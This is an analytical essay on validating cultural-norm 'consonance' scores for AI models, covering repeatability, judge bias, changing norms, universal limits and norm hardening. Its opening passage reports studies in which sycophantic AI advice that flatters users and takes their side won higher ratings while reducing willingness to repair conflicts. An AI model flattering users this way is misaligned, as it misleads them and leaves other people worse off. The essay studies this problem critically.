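The user ratings that developers already collect are a poor way to validate a consonance score, because users can like advice that leaves someone else worse off. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read AI advice about a conflict between people. Sycophantic advice, which flatters the user or takes their side, raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points and willingness to return by 0.83, but lowered willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34 points.

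*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that appeals to social norms could make people like a chatbot more while making their trust in it depend less on whether it was right. An AI model that follows local manners very well might therefore do more harm when it gives wrong medical advice, because people are more likely to believe it.

A validation study should measure several outcomes separately, since one can improve while another worsens. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), which studies AI models that use the speech of a user's social group, distinguishes trust from satisfaction, frustration and the feeling of connection with the model.

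Comparing AI models with one another would be a weak design, because with ten models a correlation between consonance and an outcome would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. An evaluator could learn more by taking a set of messages, editing a random half to break one norm, and comparing how recipients respond. For ethical reasons, ordinary work emails would suit this better than real condolences. The evaluator could also test a prediction suggested by the 2007 depression study, that breaking a norm will do more damage where people agree on it strongly.

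### Checking that a score is repeatable

A score can't predict anything reliably if it changes whenever the evaluator rewords the prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with twelve AI models and ten questions from international values surveys. They used 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and also repeated identical prompts. For each AI model and question, they calculated:

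noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between AI models

For 49 of 117 valid combinations, the noise was larger than the typical difference between AI models. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. The same change moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11 units.

Most of these AI models are small or old, and the questions are about stated values rather than behaviour. The ratio also has a weakness as a test of stability, because if all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be tiny and even a very steady model would fail.

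For consonance, it makes more sense to compare the noise with the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose two AI models score 0.79 and 0.74, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.04 across wordings of the test. With one wording, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.057, which is larger than the 0.05 gap. Averaging over ten independent wordings reduces the standard deviation to about 0.018, which makes the gap fairly clear.

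The order of answers can matter as much as the wording. In a multiple-choice test by Borah and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B chose the answer that followed the cultural norm 65 per cent of the time when it came first and 98 per cent when it came second. Free-form tasks avoid this problem.

A score also applies only to the version of the AI model tested. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that companies can update the AI models they host without telling anyone. The evaluator should therefore record the date and version, and rerun a fixed set of tasks from time to time.

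### Checking the judges

A high correlation with community members' judgements is not enough to validate an AI judge. As *Toward Cultural Alignment* explains, a judge can rank outputs correctly and still score all of them too generously. If it adds 0.10 to every score, comparisons between AI models remain valid, but a model with a true score of 0.72 will appear to meet a target of 0.80.

Agreement between an AI judge and human raters also depends on what information the judge has. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of native annotators at 0.93, but GPT-4o could compare each response with a human reference answer. A judge of free-form conduct will often have no reference answer.

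### When norms change

The Brazilian answer keys, eigenvalue ratios and average competence changed little between 2001 and 2011. But goals such as a home and a close family probably change more slowly than manners.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to change rapidly as a basic feature of norms. In this theory, people maintain norms through sanctions, from prison sentences to frowns and gossip. Norms can change gradually as people alter their habits, or abruptly when an institution such as a court intervenes. Norms about AI models may be especially unstable because people are still getting used to these models.

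The old and new keys can correlate highly even when an important norm has changed. Suppose one norm in a ranked list of 20 climbs from last place to tenth while the others keep their order. The rank correlation between the two lists is still about 0.92. If that norm is "tell the recipient that an AI model helped to write this", an AI model may score well against the old key while annoying many people. The evaluator should compare the keys norm by norm and repeat the interviews sooner after an event that could change expectations.

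Every published score should come with a date and a named population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reading any such score as alignment with a specified population under specified conditions, rather than as a lasting measure of human values.

### The case for matching local norms

Even a stable, well-validated score does not show whether an AI model ought to conform to a community's norms. One argument for conformity is that many norms are arbitrary. Whether people open a gift at once or later matters little as long as the giver and receiver expect the same thing. An AI model that follows the local custom avoids needless offence and does not impose its developers' manners on everybody else.

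People can conform without giving up their freedom. In the 2024 Brazilian study, people with a stronger sense of personal agency, meaning confidence in their ability to act and to cope with setbacks, had higher consonance. Dressler and colleagues suggest that people often use their agency to pursue the goals their society values. An AI model that knows local expectations could help its users pursue those goals.

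The main objection is that an answer key records what people expect, and those expectations may be unjust. Suppose a community agrees that a daughter should leave school to look after her younger siblings. An AI model that advises this would score higher on consonance than one that suggests other childcare. Dressler and colleagues themselves note that women and ethnic minorities in some societies act to escape constraints that the culture approves.

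The health evidence does not resolve this objection. If people suffer because others look down on them for breaking a norm, consonance will predict well-being even when everyone would be better off without the norm. In such a community, helping one person conform may reduce that person's stress without removing its cause.

People may also expect each other to follow a norm that few of them support. Most privately dislike it but assume that their neighbours approve, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Consensus analysis could still find excellent agreement, because everyone correctly reports what others appear to expect. An evaluator can check for this by also asking respondents whether they themselves think people should follow the norm. These answers should stay out of the answer key, but a large gap between them and the reported expectations is a good reason not to train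 an AI model to promote the norm.

Communities also have accepted ways of bending their own rules. Brazilians speak of *o jeitinho*, a knack for getting round a formal requirement, for example by persuading a clerk to overlook a missing document. They see it as sometimes necessary but also controversial. If the list of norms used for scoring contained only the formal rule, an AI model would lose points for mentioning a workaround that is common knowledge in the community.

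### Limits that hold everywhere

An AI model should refuse some requests whatever the local norm is, such as a request for help to force someone into marriage. A universal limit protects people whom the majority's expectations would harm and who may have had little influence on the answer key. AI models may also represent these people worst. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) discusses research in which AI models more closely matched the survey answers of people with more education and higher social class.

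Opponents can reply that someone has to write the limits, and that a company may mistake its own customs for universal morality. It is far easier to justify applying a ban on forced marriage everywhere than a rule against advising people to defer to their parents.

Current safeguards also do not always apply evenly, though a limit meant to hold everywhere should not depend on the language of a question or the role the model plays. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 AI models on questions about the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to the local language made the models refuse less often when they played a local person, but more often when they answered as an observer.

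The best compromise is probably a short, public list of limits, each with a stated reason, which the evaluator applies separately from the consonance score. Suppose a key contains 50 equally important norms, three of which require serious harm. An AI model that follows all 50 scores 1.00, while one that rejects only the three harmful norms scores 0.94, so the worse model ranks first. The evaluator can correct this by removing the three norms from the score and testing them separately. The evaluator should publish the removed norms so that the community can see where the developer has overruled it.

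### The case for richer judgement

A different criticism is that no list of norms can capture how people understand one another. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but only the wink means something. Similarly, an AI model can include every expected element in a condolence message and still sound insincere.

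Orlowski and colleagues argue that cultural alignment exists only in particular interactions, and that 90 per cent accuracy does not establish cultural depth. They recommend studying AI models in real settings with ethnographic methods and feedback from diverse users. Leibo and colleagues further support this view by arguing that people follow many norms that they cannot put into words. A person may notice at once that someone is standing too close, but would probably never mention the proper distance in a free list.

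Ethnographers making qualitative judgements may read the same message differently, and a developer can't easily tell from their essays whether this year's AI model is better than last year's. *CURE* (2025) tries to score richer qualities, including how well a response captures connotation and differences between subgroups. Three trained annotators rated 400 responses and agreed fairly well, with coefficients of 0.65 to 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement). They agreed least on how specific a response was to a subgroup, where cultural detail matters most.

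The two approaches work best together. Dressler's method starts with open interviews, and an evaluator could also finish with them, by asking community members to read some of the highest-scoring messages and explain what still seems wrong. If several readers find the messages cold, the evaluator can investigate that in the next round of interviews.

### Could AI models harden the norms?

The answer key has so far come from people, but if AI models write a large share of a community's messages, they may begin to influence it. Suppose 60 per cent of people end their condolence messages with a formal closing, and over several years the share falls to 40 per cent. If by then an AI model writes half of all condolence messages and always includes the closing, 70 per cent of them will have one. A newcomer would conclude that the norm was getting stronger, even though fewer people were following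 it.

The next round of interviews might then find more agreement about formal closings, which would raise the AI model's score even though its behaviour had not changed. A developer could mistake the higher score for better alignment. This would most harm people trying to change a norm, because gradual change depends on others seeing them depart from it.

No study appears to have tested whether AI models harden local norms in this way. The experiment with Indian and American writers shows that AI suggestions can change how people write, at least during one session. But those suggestions pulled Indian participants towards Western styles, weakening local habits rather than preserving them. The researchers warn that such text may end up in later training data, which would reinforce the shift. A highly consonant AI model might avoid this homogenisation, but it would then fix each community's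 norms as they were when its members were last interviewed.

A custom need not harden, since people may tire of identical messages and value an unusual, personal one more. An update to a popular AI model could also change a custom almost overnight, as a court ruling can.

Evaluators can watch for these effects by recording how much each respondent uses AI models and comparing the answers of heavy and light users. If only heavy users come to see formal closings as essential, the AI model is a likely cause, although people who already liked formality may also be more likely to use it. Developers can reduce the risk by letting users depart from a norm without an argument. Borah and colleagues found that AI models already relax norms mainly when the stakes are low or everyone involved prefers it, and hold to them more when a situation involves respect, ritual or family duty. That seems a sensible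 default for etiquette, but it would least help someone who wants to question a family duty.
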